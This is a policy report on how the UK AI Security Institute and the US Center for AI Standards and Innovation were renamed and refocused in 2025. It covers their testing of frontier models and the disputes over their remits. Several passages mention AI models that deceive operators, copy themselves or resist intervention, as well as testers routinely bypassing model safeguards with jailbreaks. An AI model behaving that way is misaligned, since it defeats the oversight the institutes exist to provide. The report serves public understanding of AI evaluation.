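# The renaming and refocusing of the UK and US AI safety institutes in 2025

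## The two institutes and the summits before 2025

In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. On 14 February 2025 the UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute (both names shorten to AISI). In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This report calls them the UK institute and the US center, whatever the year.

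Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. To judge whether anything else was lost, readers need to know what the institutes originally set out to do and what power they had to do it.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023, the companies that built frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, were almost the only ones testing them for dangers. Each developer chose the tests, ran them and decided what to publish. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023), then the UK's Prime Minister, used this to argue for a public body that would test models. He argued that developers did not always understand what their models might become capable of and were racing one another, so the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

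He also argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, even if the companies are completely trustworthy. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), explained that testing for these risks requires very sensitive knowledge that the state holds. In the paper, ministers also complained that developers' own tests followed no common standard and that nobody outside could verify the results.

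The Indian Express, in a 2026 account of the institute, traced its origin to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. All three companies publicly welcomed the institute when it launched. Their goodwill mattered because Sunak did not intend to compel them yet. He asked how a government could write laws for something it did not fully understand. At the close of the summit, he said that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary but that for now it was better to move quickly without them, as Bracknell News reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*.

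### Two foundings in one week

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that Sunak announced in April 2023 and gave £100 million. The Taskforce became the institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of the international summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, would stay on as chair. The institute kept the Taskforce's safety research and testing. The Taskforce's other work, finding public-sector uses for AI and building up the country's AI capabilities, went to policy teams in the institute's own ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By early 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*.

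President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later the US Department of Commerce, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), announced that it would establish an institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at Bletchley with Vice President Kamala Harris at the time. The American announcement came a day before the British launch, though Sunak had promised his institute the week before. A better basis for the UK's claim to have the world's first is that its team had already been at work for four months, while the US center still had to find a director and staff.

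Bletchley was the first in a series of summits, and the UK and US governments made most of their international promises on AI testing at the first two.

- Bletchley Park, 1 and 2 November 2023: 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety, and 11 of them agreed with the leading developers to collaborate on testing, by the count in the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*.
- Seoul, 21 and 22 May 2024: governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and Raimondo announced plans for a network of institutes that would first meet in the San Francisco area.
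- Paris, 10 and 11 February 2025: France hosted the AI Action Summit, and the UK renamed its institute three days after it closed.
- New Delhi, February 2026: India hosted the AI Impact Summit, by which time both testing bodies had new names.

### What each body was for

The UK institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Under the founding paper it would test advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between government, companies, researchers and foreign partners. The paper set four areas for the early tests:

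- Dual-use capabilities: the help a model could give to someone attacking computer systems, making biological or chemical weapons, or running a disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts: biased outputs, discrimination, psychological effects, loss of privacy, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
- System safety and security: how well a developer's safeguards hold up when somebody tries to break them.
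- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its human operators, copy itself without help, or adapt to attempts to intervene.

Ministers expected the list to grow with the institute. They also wrote that both safety and security were in scope. They defined AI safety as understanding and preventing harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, including psychological and economic ones. They defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. Under those definitions, testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent is safety work, so the later name uses "security" more broadly than the 2023 paper did.

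The US center started out closer to NIST's usual work. The US Department of Commerce listed standards first among the center's tasks, covering the safety, security and testing of AI models and the authentication of AI-generated content. The department also promised testing environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known impacts. By late October 2024, it counted about 280 members in the AI safety consortium it had set up alongside the center.

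US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategic vision for the US AI Safety Institute as the Seoul summit opened. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the institute's goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading AI safety practices, and supporting the institutions that work on AI safety. The institute's planned activities included testing models, developing guidelines, and conducting technical research.

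Five months later, on 24 October, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which made the center the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary tests before and after release. The center was to assess risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", with nuclear risk left to the Energy Department. Testers were also to address discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. FedScoop reported that the center had 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. That deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

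### No power over developers

Neither institute could compel companies to do anything. The UK government wrote that its institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for decisions to release a model. For access to models, the institute relied on companies' cooperation. Leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government said it would "seek" the same for the institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute still has no legal power to compel companies to share their models, and that giving it this power would require legislation.

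On 29 August 2024, the US center announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the center to receive major new models before and after their public release. The center and the companies would also research together how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the center planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with the UK institute. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a developer that disliked a finding could still release its model.

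### How a pre-deployment test worked

The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US center. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that the test was very useful. The post suggested that the testers had only shallow access to the model, in which case they could easily miss dangerous abilities that users with more time and better techniques would eventually find. This was a guess based on what Anthropic had not said, but the worry that testers will miss such abilities is sound and applies to every test of this kind.

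In the autumn the two bodies jointly tested an upgraded version of the same model, which Anthropic supplied for a limited period before releasing it on 22 October 2024. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran trial versions of their tests on a set of practice tasks. They read through the results by hand, looking for a badly worded prompt or broken software that might make the model look weaker than it was. They fixed what they found, ran the full set and reviewed the results.

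Some tests were plain questions with known answers. In others the model worked as an agent, using software tools to take actions. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command to type. The program ran the command in an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back, repeating this until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Human experts also watched the model at work, and others tried to get around its safeguards through conversation.

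The two bodies ran separate tests and compared notes. They covered biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison they gave the tasks to the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gave these headline scores:

| Tester and task | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
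|---|---|---|
| US center, 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK institute, cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| US center, improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% |
| UK institute, software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK institute, general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

The small gaps mean very little. On the US cyber challenges, the difference between 32.5% and 35% is one task out of 40. NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

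The model's measured ability in biology depended on the tools the testers gave it. The US center used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, for which human experts with doctorates had provided baseline scores. Without tools, the model scored well below the experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. When the testers gave it bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

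Both bodies got past the model's safeguards using jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer a request it is meant to refuse). The US center succeeded in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks. The UK institute, which also used some of its own, succeeded routinely. Both had seen the same result in earlier research on other models.

Anthropic received the findings before it released the model. The public got them on 19 November, four weeks after release, except for the UK institute's biology results, which the institute chose not to publish. NIST did not report in its summary whether Anthropic changed anything in response. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledges the joint test and a separate assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The US AISI and UK AISI report opens with a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that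 the model was safe or fit for release. The testers wrote that more time and money would have allowed firmer conclusions.

### TRAINS and the test of o1

The day after publishing those results, the US center announced a taskforce to bring the rest of the government into its testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* named it Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The center chaired it, and the first members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests together and run joint assessments in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, where a standards agency has limited expertise. By May 2026, more than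 ten agencies were taking part.

Specialists from two of those members, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency, helped with the next joint test, of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. They read transcripts of the model's attempts at the US cyber challenges and assessed how realistic the tasks were. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 in three fields but did not test its safeguards; the version they received did not yet have all the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one. That version also had trouble using tools, and the testers had to adapt their software to work around this. Given ten tries at each task, o1 solved 45% of the 40 US challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks, it tied with the best comparison model at 46%.

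These scores are all out of date now. The US challenges were puzzles from hacking competitions, and the best model of late 2024 failed more than half of them. In 2026, the UK institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, according to The Indian Express.

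## The UK remit before and after February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a press release that day, his department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and Kyle promised that its work "won't change". The institute's 2023 founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things it would test for, so the two statements are consistent only if the institute had never done much of that work.

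Kyle and his department explained the change in four texts. On 14 February, the UK government published a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology, and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

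### What ministers added, kept and excluded

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the UK's interior ministry. The first subject named for it was AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and it would look for ways to stop abusers from using the technology. In Munich, Kyle said that reports of such material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, had quadrupled in a year. The founding paper had listed "cyber-criminality" among the forms of misuse to test for, without naming fraud or child abuse, so the new team greatly extended an existing topic to cover everyday crime.

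On 14 February the government also announced that the institute would partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The partnership may not have been new, since ten days later Kyle told Onwurah that the institute's scientists already "collaborate closely" with Dstl on models' dual-use scientific abilities.

Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and to share the results with allies but not with the public. He had mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, earlier in the speech. The founding paper had already included open-source systems and set no limit by country, so this too was mostly a change of emphasis.

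The table compares the founding paper with the February texts.

| Topic | Founding paper, 2023 | Press release, 14 February | Speech, 14 February | Letter and statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Only as "cyber-criminality" | Included | Included | Included |
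| Strength of developers' safeguards | Included | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Psychological harm and privacy | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Freedom of speech had never been one of the institute's test areas, so ruling it out did not change the institute's plans. The closest topic in the founding paper was large-scale disinformation, which no February text mentions by name. Ministers neither kept nor excluded psychological harm and privacy, so these documents do not show whether the institute would still study topics such as emotional manipulation by chatbots.

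The wording of the exclusion also varied. In the press release and the letter, the institute "will not focus" on bias, which sounds like a new decision. In the written statement, issued on the same day as the letter, Kyle said that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name reflected priorities it had "always focussed on". This wording describes an existing remit. Kyle gave Parliament both versions, so the texts alone do not show whether he thought he was changing the remit or describing it.

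### Human control in the speech and the press release

In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He described the first signs of AI agents that act of their own accord. He then cited the possibility, raised in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that some risks will come from the models themselves, with no malicious person involved. He said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". He repeated Bengio's warning in the letter and the written statement.

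None of this is in the press release. The dangers it lists are weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI. Misuse was one of the founding paper's four test areas. Somebody who read the press release alone could reasonably conclude that the institute had dropped the other three, but the speech implies that it dropped bias and kept nearly everything else, including the risk that most worries AI safety researchers.

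Early press coverage relied on the press release. *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that the institute would now be "dedicated to" countering AI cyber threats. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, described a move away from building reliable and ethical AI and towards fighting crime and security threats. Neither article mentioned human control.

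The speech has turned out to be the better guide to the institute's remit. In October 2025, Lloyd (2025), answering a House of Lords question for the department in *AI Security Institute*, listed risks from autonomous systems as part of the institute's work, alongside cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that a minister told the Lords in January 2026 that the institute's research included AI abilities "that would test the limits of human control". By October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the government also wanted the institute to help work out how to respond to and contain incidents caused by AI agents, after frontier models had hacked real organisations during tests.

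### How much work the institute had done on bias

The UK AI Safety Institute had done some work on bias, mostly early on. In February 2024 it published three case studies based on its demonstrations at the Bletchley summit, and one of them was about bias.

In the first half of that study, staff repeated a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues on image generators. They gave the same prompts to newer and more varied models and kept the first 12 images from each. The pictures were better than before, but the stereotypes remained. In some cases, the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

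For the second half, staff designed their own test. They invented profiles of teenagers with various school interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. A language model played the teenager's friend, as some apps do, and recommended a career. The staff chose careers because the harm from bad advice can be measured in lost earnings. When a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, one model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

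The institute warned that the demonstrations behind these numbers were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluations. In the same document, it said that its next studies of societal impacts would concentrate on psychological effects and on how AI affects people's beliefs.

Societal impacts remained one of four testing priorities. Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, would lead that work, but did not name bias as part of it. By October 2024, the examples of societal impacts in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* were whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that winter did not cover bias either.

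Kyle's "won't change" claim is therefore roughly right about the work in progress in early 2025. His department went further and overstated its case when a spokesperson told the technology news site UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute" (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards*, 2025). The founding paper had put bias in a box headed "Evaluation priorities". At the launch, the UK government gave the ability to check training data for bias as an example of the tools the institute would provide. Sunak had promised that the institute would explore all the risks, starting with "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

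So the exclusion stopped little or no work already under way, but it cancelled a public promise and made it harder for the institute to return to the subject. Running the careers test on each new frontier model would have taken few resources, but after February 2025 staff who wanted to do it would have had to argue against the minister's stated policy.

### The government's reasons

Kyle's main argument was economic. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, aimed to spread AI through the economy and public services. Kyle said in Munich that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so work on security helps growth. Ministers had also argued in the 2023 founding paper that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". This is a fair argument for having an institute, but it doesn't explain why bias should be left out, because an employer who fears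 that a hiring tool will discriminate has as good a reason to hold back as one who fears hackers.

He also argued that the change matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing", but cited no survey for this in any of the four texts. It is plausible that most people would give nerve agents priority over stereotyped pictures, but that is a reason to rank bias lower, and the government did more than rank it lower.

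Kyle briefly gave a better reason. The institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be", he said, and so they do not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. People disagree about what fair treatment is, and scientists have no mandate to settle the question. An institute that seemed to take sides could also lose the cross-party support it needs. Still, the careers test shows that staff can measure how a model treats two groups and leave others to judge whether the treatment is fair. They already do much the same with weapons, where they report what a model can do and ministers decide how to respond.

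The last reason was urgency. Kyle told the conference that in 2024 models had for the first time reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that testers could get past the safeguards of every model they had examined. He thought those abilities were almost certain to keep growing, which was a reason for a government short of specialists to assign them to the dangers that could kill the most people.

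### The agreement with Anthropic

The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic in the press release that renamed the institute. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it the day before. The government credited the agreement to its new Sovereign AI unit, a team separate from the institute.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI. The two sides would explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online. They would look for further projects in scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI and support for start-ups. The government could also use Anthropic's Economic Index, which contains data on how people use its models, to judge how AI is affecting the economy. The one clause on the institute commits both sides to "continue their research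 collaboration" on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it gave the institute no new right to see Anthropic's models.

The government left its later purchasing decisions open, and DSIT went on to choose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, beginning with help for people looking for work. DSIT's institute therefore looks for faults in Anthropic's models while other DSIT officials build public services on them. Nothing suggests that this has softened a test result, but DSIT now has more to lose from a bad result.

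### The objections

On the day the name changed, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, called for evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, was more worried about defence than about bias. She took the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI by the armed forces and security services. She argued that such systems can themselves endanger national security, because they have cyber weaknesses and an enemy may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the prospect of the AI Security Institute investigating these risks, but feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would lead to the systems being declared safe too early.

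The government can answer part of this criticism. Kyle described the work with Dstl as assessing what models could do in science with both civil and military uses, not as approving them for military use, and the institute has refused since 2023 to declare any system safe. But a general or a sales team can still treat a completed test as a pass. The government has little answer on insulation from industry, since the institute depends on developers' goodwill for access and its parent department had just signed an agreement with one of them.

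The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI can serve society, objected to the narrowing of the remit. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias from it. In his full statement, which Say published in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he also criticised a wider pivot from safety to national security that would neglect AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, which Kyle quoted on risks from the models themselves, treats bias, discrimination and privacy as well-established harms. Birtwistle also disputed Kyle's claim about public expectations, saying that people do not want AI adopted without assurances of safety. He told The Independent that scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK showed how neglecting the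 problem could turn the public against the technology.

Kyle answered that other parts of his department deal with bias. In his letter to Onwurah, he cited its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that AI systems are safe and responsible to use) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported new ways of tackling bias and discrimination. The challenge had ended by the time of a later written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, in which a minister described it as something "we ran".

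By February 2026 the government was relying mainly on existing law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that equality and data protection law apply to AI as they do to any other technology (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked about private companies, since the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities. Narayan replied that equality law covers private bodies too, particularly as employers. He conceded that in most cases regulators check compliance after a product's release, and cited the institute as the body that examines models beforehand. This answers Birtwistle only in part. People who suffer discrimination from an AI system can go to a regulator or a court, but the institute, the only public body Narayan named as examining frontier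 models before release, has been instructed not to focus on discrimination.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was more concerned about transparency. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He argued that if the government stopped asking what data goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms would settle the matter in private. The department told UKTN that it remained committed to tackling bias by supporting regulators and the market. This did not address Dudfield's point about training data, which the institute had offered to examine in 2023.

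Other critics saw the new name as part of a turn towards American priorities and growth. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a legal commentary, argued that the UK had moved away from AI safety to align itself with the US, first by joining it in refusing to sign the Paris summit statement and then by renaming the institute. In the House of Lords in March 2026, the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell complained that ministers had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while shifting their language from safety to growth, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026). The timing and the language support these critics, but the remit changed less than the vocabulary. A minister whose main aim was to drop safety would have had little reason to tell defence officials that losing control of AI would be catastrophic.

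Some reactions were milder. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said that the institute's name might change "but the work needs to go on".

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, thought the government had changed too little. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would collect and spread good practice in using AI. The government could answer that it had given such work to other teams, such as the Sovereign AI unit, and that a body promoting a technology is badly placed to test it. Bhatti also wrote that the rebranding "achieves little", because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats.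 She meant this as a criticism, but it supports Kyle's claim that the work would continue much as before.

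## The US remit before and after June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, renamed the US center and published a list of six tasks for it. He kept its testing of American models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and added tasks it had not had under Biden, such as assessing rival countries' AI and resisting foreign regulation. The list omitted discrimination, privacy and the risk from autonomous systems, which the Biden-era documents had included. Lutnick did not mention these omissions, whereas Kyle had told Parliament what the UK institute would not focus on.

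### From January to May 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), within days of taking office in January 2025. On 23 January he signed his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a December 2025 order, he described the policy he had ended as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (White House, 2025).

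The center survived. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, traces the center's creation to Biden's order, but the Commerce Department had announced it separately as part of NIST, and the center had made its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports, however, that it had lost its political backing and was left out of the Paris summit in February.

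In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised agreement to the center's consortium of outside research partners. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The earlier version had encouraged work on finding and correcting discrimination by AI models. The agreement did not restrict what the center's own staff could test, but it was an early sign that the new remit would leave out fairness.

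According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick told an awards ceremony on 27 May that people wanted somewhere to go to ask "Is this a safe model?", but that the government was "not going to regulate it". Two days later, Axios reported that the administration planned to call the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of its sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. If Axios was right, officials were still prepared to keep "safety" in the name less than a week before they dropped it, which makes the final name weaker evidence of a long-held plan to abandon the subject.

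### The six tasks

The table compares the tasks in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) with the center's work and instructions under Biden.

| Task in June 2025 | Under Biden | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Standards and guidelines for safety, security and testing | Inherited, without "safety" |
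| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks "such as" cyber, biological and chemical ones | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; instructions to test in the same three fields and for "system autonomy" | Inherited, without autonomy |
| Assess American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition | Tests of American models | Mostly new |
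| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Not a listed task | New |
| Develop and run tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office | The TRAINS taskforce | Inherited |
| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and ensure US dominance of international AI standards | Cooperation with other countries' institutes | New purpose |

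The center also kept its position in government. Biden had made it the main contact for developers who wanted their models tested, and Lutnick called it industry's "primary point of contact". A week after the announcement, NIST's acting director told the agency's outside advisers that the center would stay inside NIST (Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*). Commerce added that the center would work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. That link makes most sense for the center's new work on foreign AI, since officials deciding what companies may sell abroad want to know how far behind rival countries are.

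Some of that new work is still safety testing. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears, and a company that adopts a foreign model usually has no way of knowing how its developer trained it. Looking for backdoors protects users, and Kyle had likewise told the UK institute to test models from any country. Assessing "the state of international AI competition" serves a different purpose. A report on whether Chinese developers are catching up may help ministers and generals, but it does not show whether a model is dangerous. The center's staff now had to divide their time between the two kinds of work.

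The instruction to oppose foreign regulation was a bigger break. Under Raimondo, the center worked with other countries to build a network of institutes that could share methods and compare results. Lutnick wanted it to represent American interests against governments that might restrict American products. His instructions didn't require staff to soften test results, but a testing body depends on other people believing its results, and this task gives them a reason to doubt them. If the center finds no serious problem with an American model and shares that result with a European regulator, the regulator has to wonder whether it is a scientific finding or a negotiating position on trade.

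The list leaves out several things the Biden administration had wanted. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden had asked testers to address discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. The Commerce Department's first plans had included ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and Raimondo had made advancing the science of AI safety one of the center's goals. Lutnick did not forbid any of this. Little testing was lost, because the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had covered neither bias nor privacy. As in the UK, the government mostly dropped plans that its testers had barely begun to carry out.

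### Lutnick's attack on regulation

Lutnick presented this list of testing duties as a victory over regulation. He said that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In his next sentence, he said the center would ensure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

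Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised to uphold national security standards but also promised that they would not limit anyone. It is unclear which standards he meant. The center had never had the power to limit a developer, and Lutnick named no rule that he was repealing, so the 3 June announcement did not allow companies dealing with the center to do anything that had previously been forbidden.

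The language could still affect the center's work. An official who found a serious fault in an American model would now have to report it to a Secretary who had publicly associated national security rules with censorship. This might make staff more cautious about what they recommend, although outsiders can rarely observe such effects.

In a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He paid more attention to the center's duties than to the rhetoric. He pointed to its tasks on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from domestic and foreign models, which he took as a sign that the administration thought innovation and security went together. He also said that lawmakers now had to give the center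 enough resources and authority. Carson had a reason to stress continuity, because his group wanted Congress to support the center, and Republican votes are easier to win for a body that a Republican administration has adopted than for one created under Biden. His description of the testing duties is still accurate.

Carvao thought the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards but moved the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". MeriTalk remarked that the new name "notably does not feature safety", but understood Lutnick to mean that the center would not abandon safety concerns. The task list is stronger evidence of a turn away from safety than these mild criticisms, because it omits autonomy and harms to individuals and adds a duty to fight regulation.

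Carson and Carvao are each right about a different part of the remit. The mission continued for a developer submitting an American model for tests of its hacking or biology skills. But Raimondo had wanted such tests to make AI safer for the public, and had expected other countries to do the same. Lutnick wanted them for national security and to help American companies compete, so harms unrelated to either goal no longer clearly belonged in the remit.

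### The Action Plan and a rival tester

The White House published its government-wide AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan gave the center a leading role in testing frontier models for national security risks and called for it to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Both tasks followed from the June list. The plan also went beyond Lutnick's list by making the center a partner in a military research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems.

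The White House's plan also called for the government to prepare for AI failures that might disrupt critical services. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides by one official from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and one from the center, reproduces the instruction for NIST, "including CAISI", to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and response frameworks for emergencies would cover AI. Incident response normally means noticing a break-in or breakdown, limiting the damage and getting systems running again. The June list had covered testing models and setting standards, but not what to do when a model went wrong.

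In June 2026 the White House gave agencies outside the Commerce Department the lead on some cyber testing. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. The head of the NSA would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", for which the order set up a voluntary system of early access. Trump listed the officials the NSA should consult on that decision but included nobody from Commerce.

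The order does not name the center. It doesn't contradict the 2025 remit, because Lutnick had assigned the center to lead only unclassified tests. But other agencies were now mainly responsible for the tests that determine how the government treats the most powerful models, and developers had a new reason to talk to the NSA before or instead of the center, their "primary point of contact".

### Loss of control

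Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave the list open, so the center could add loss of control, but that risk may be hard to classify as "demonstrable".

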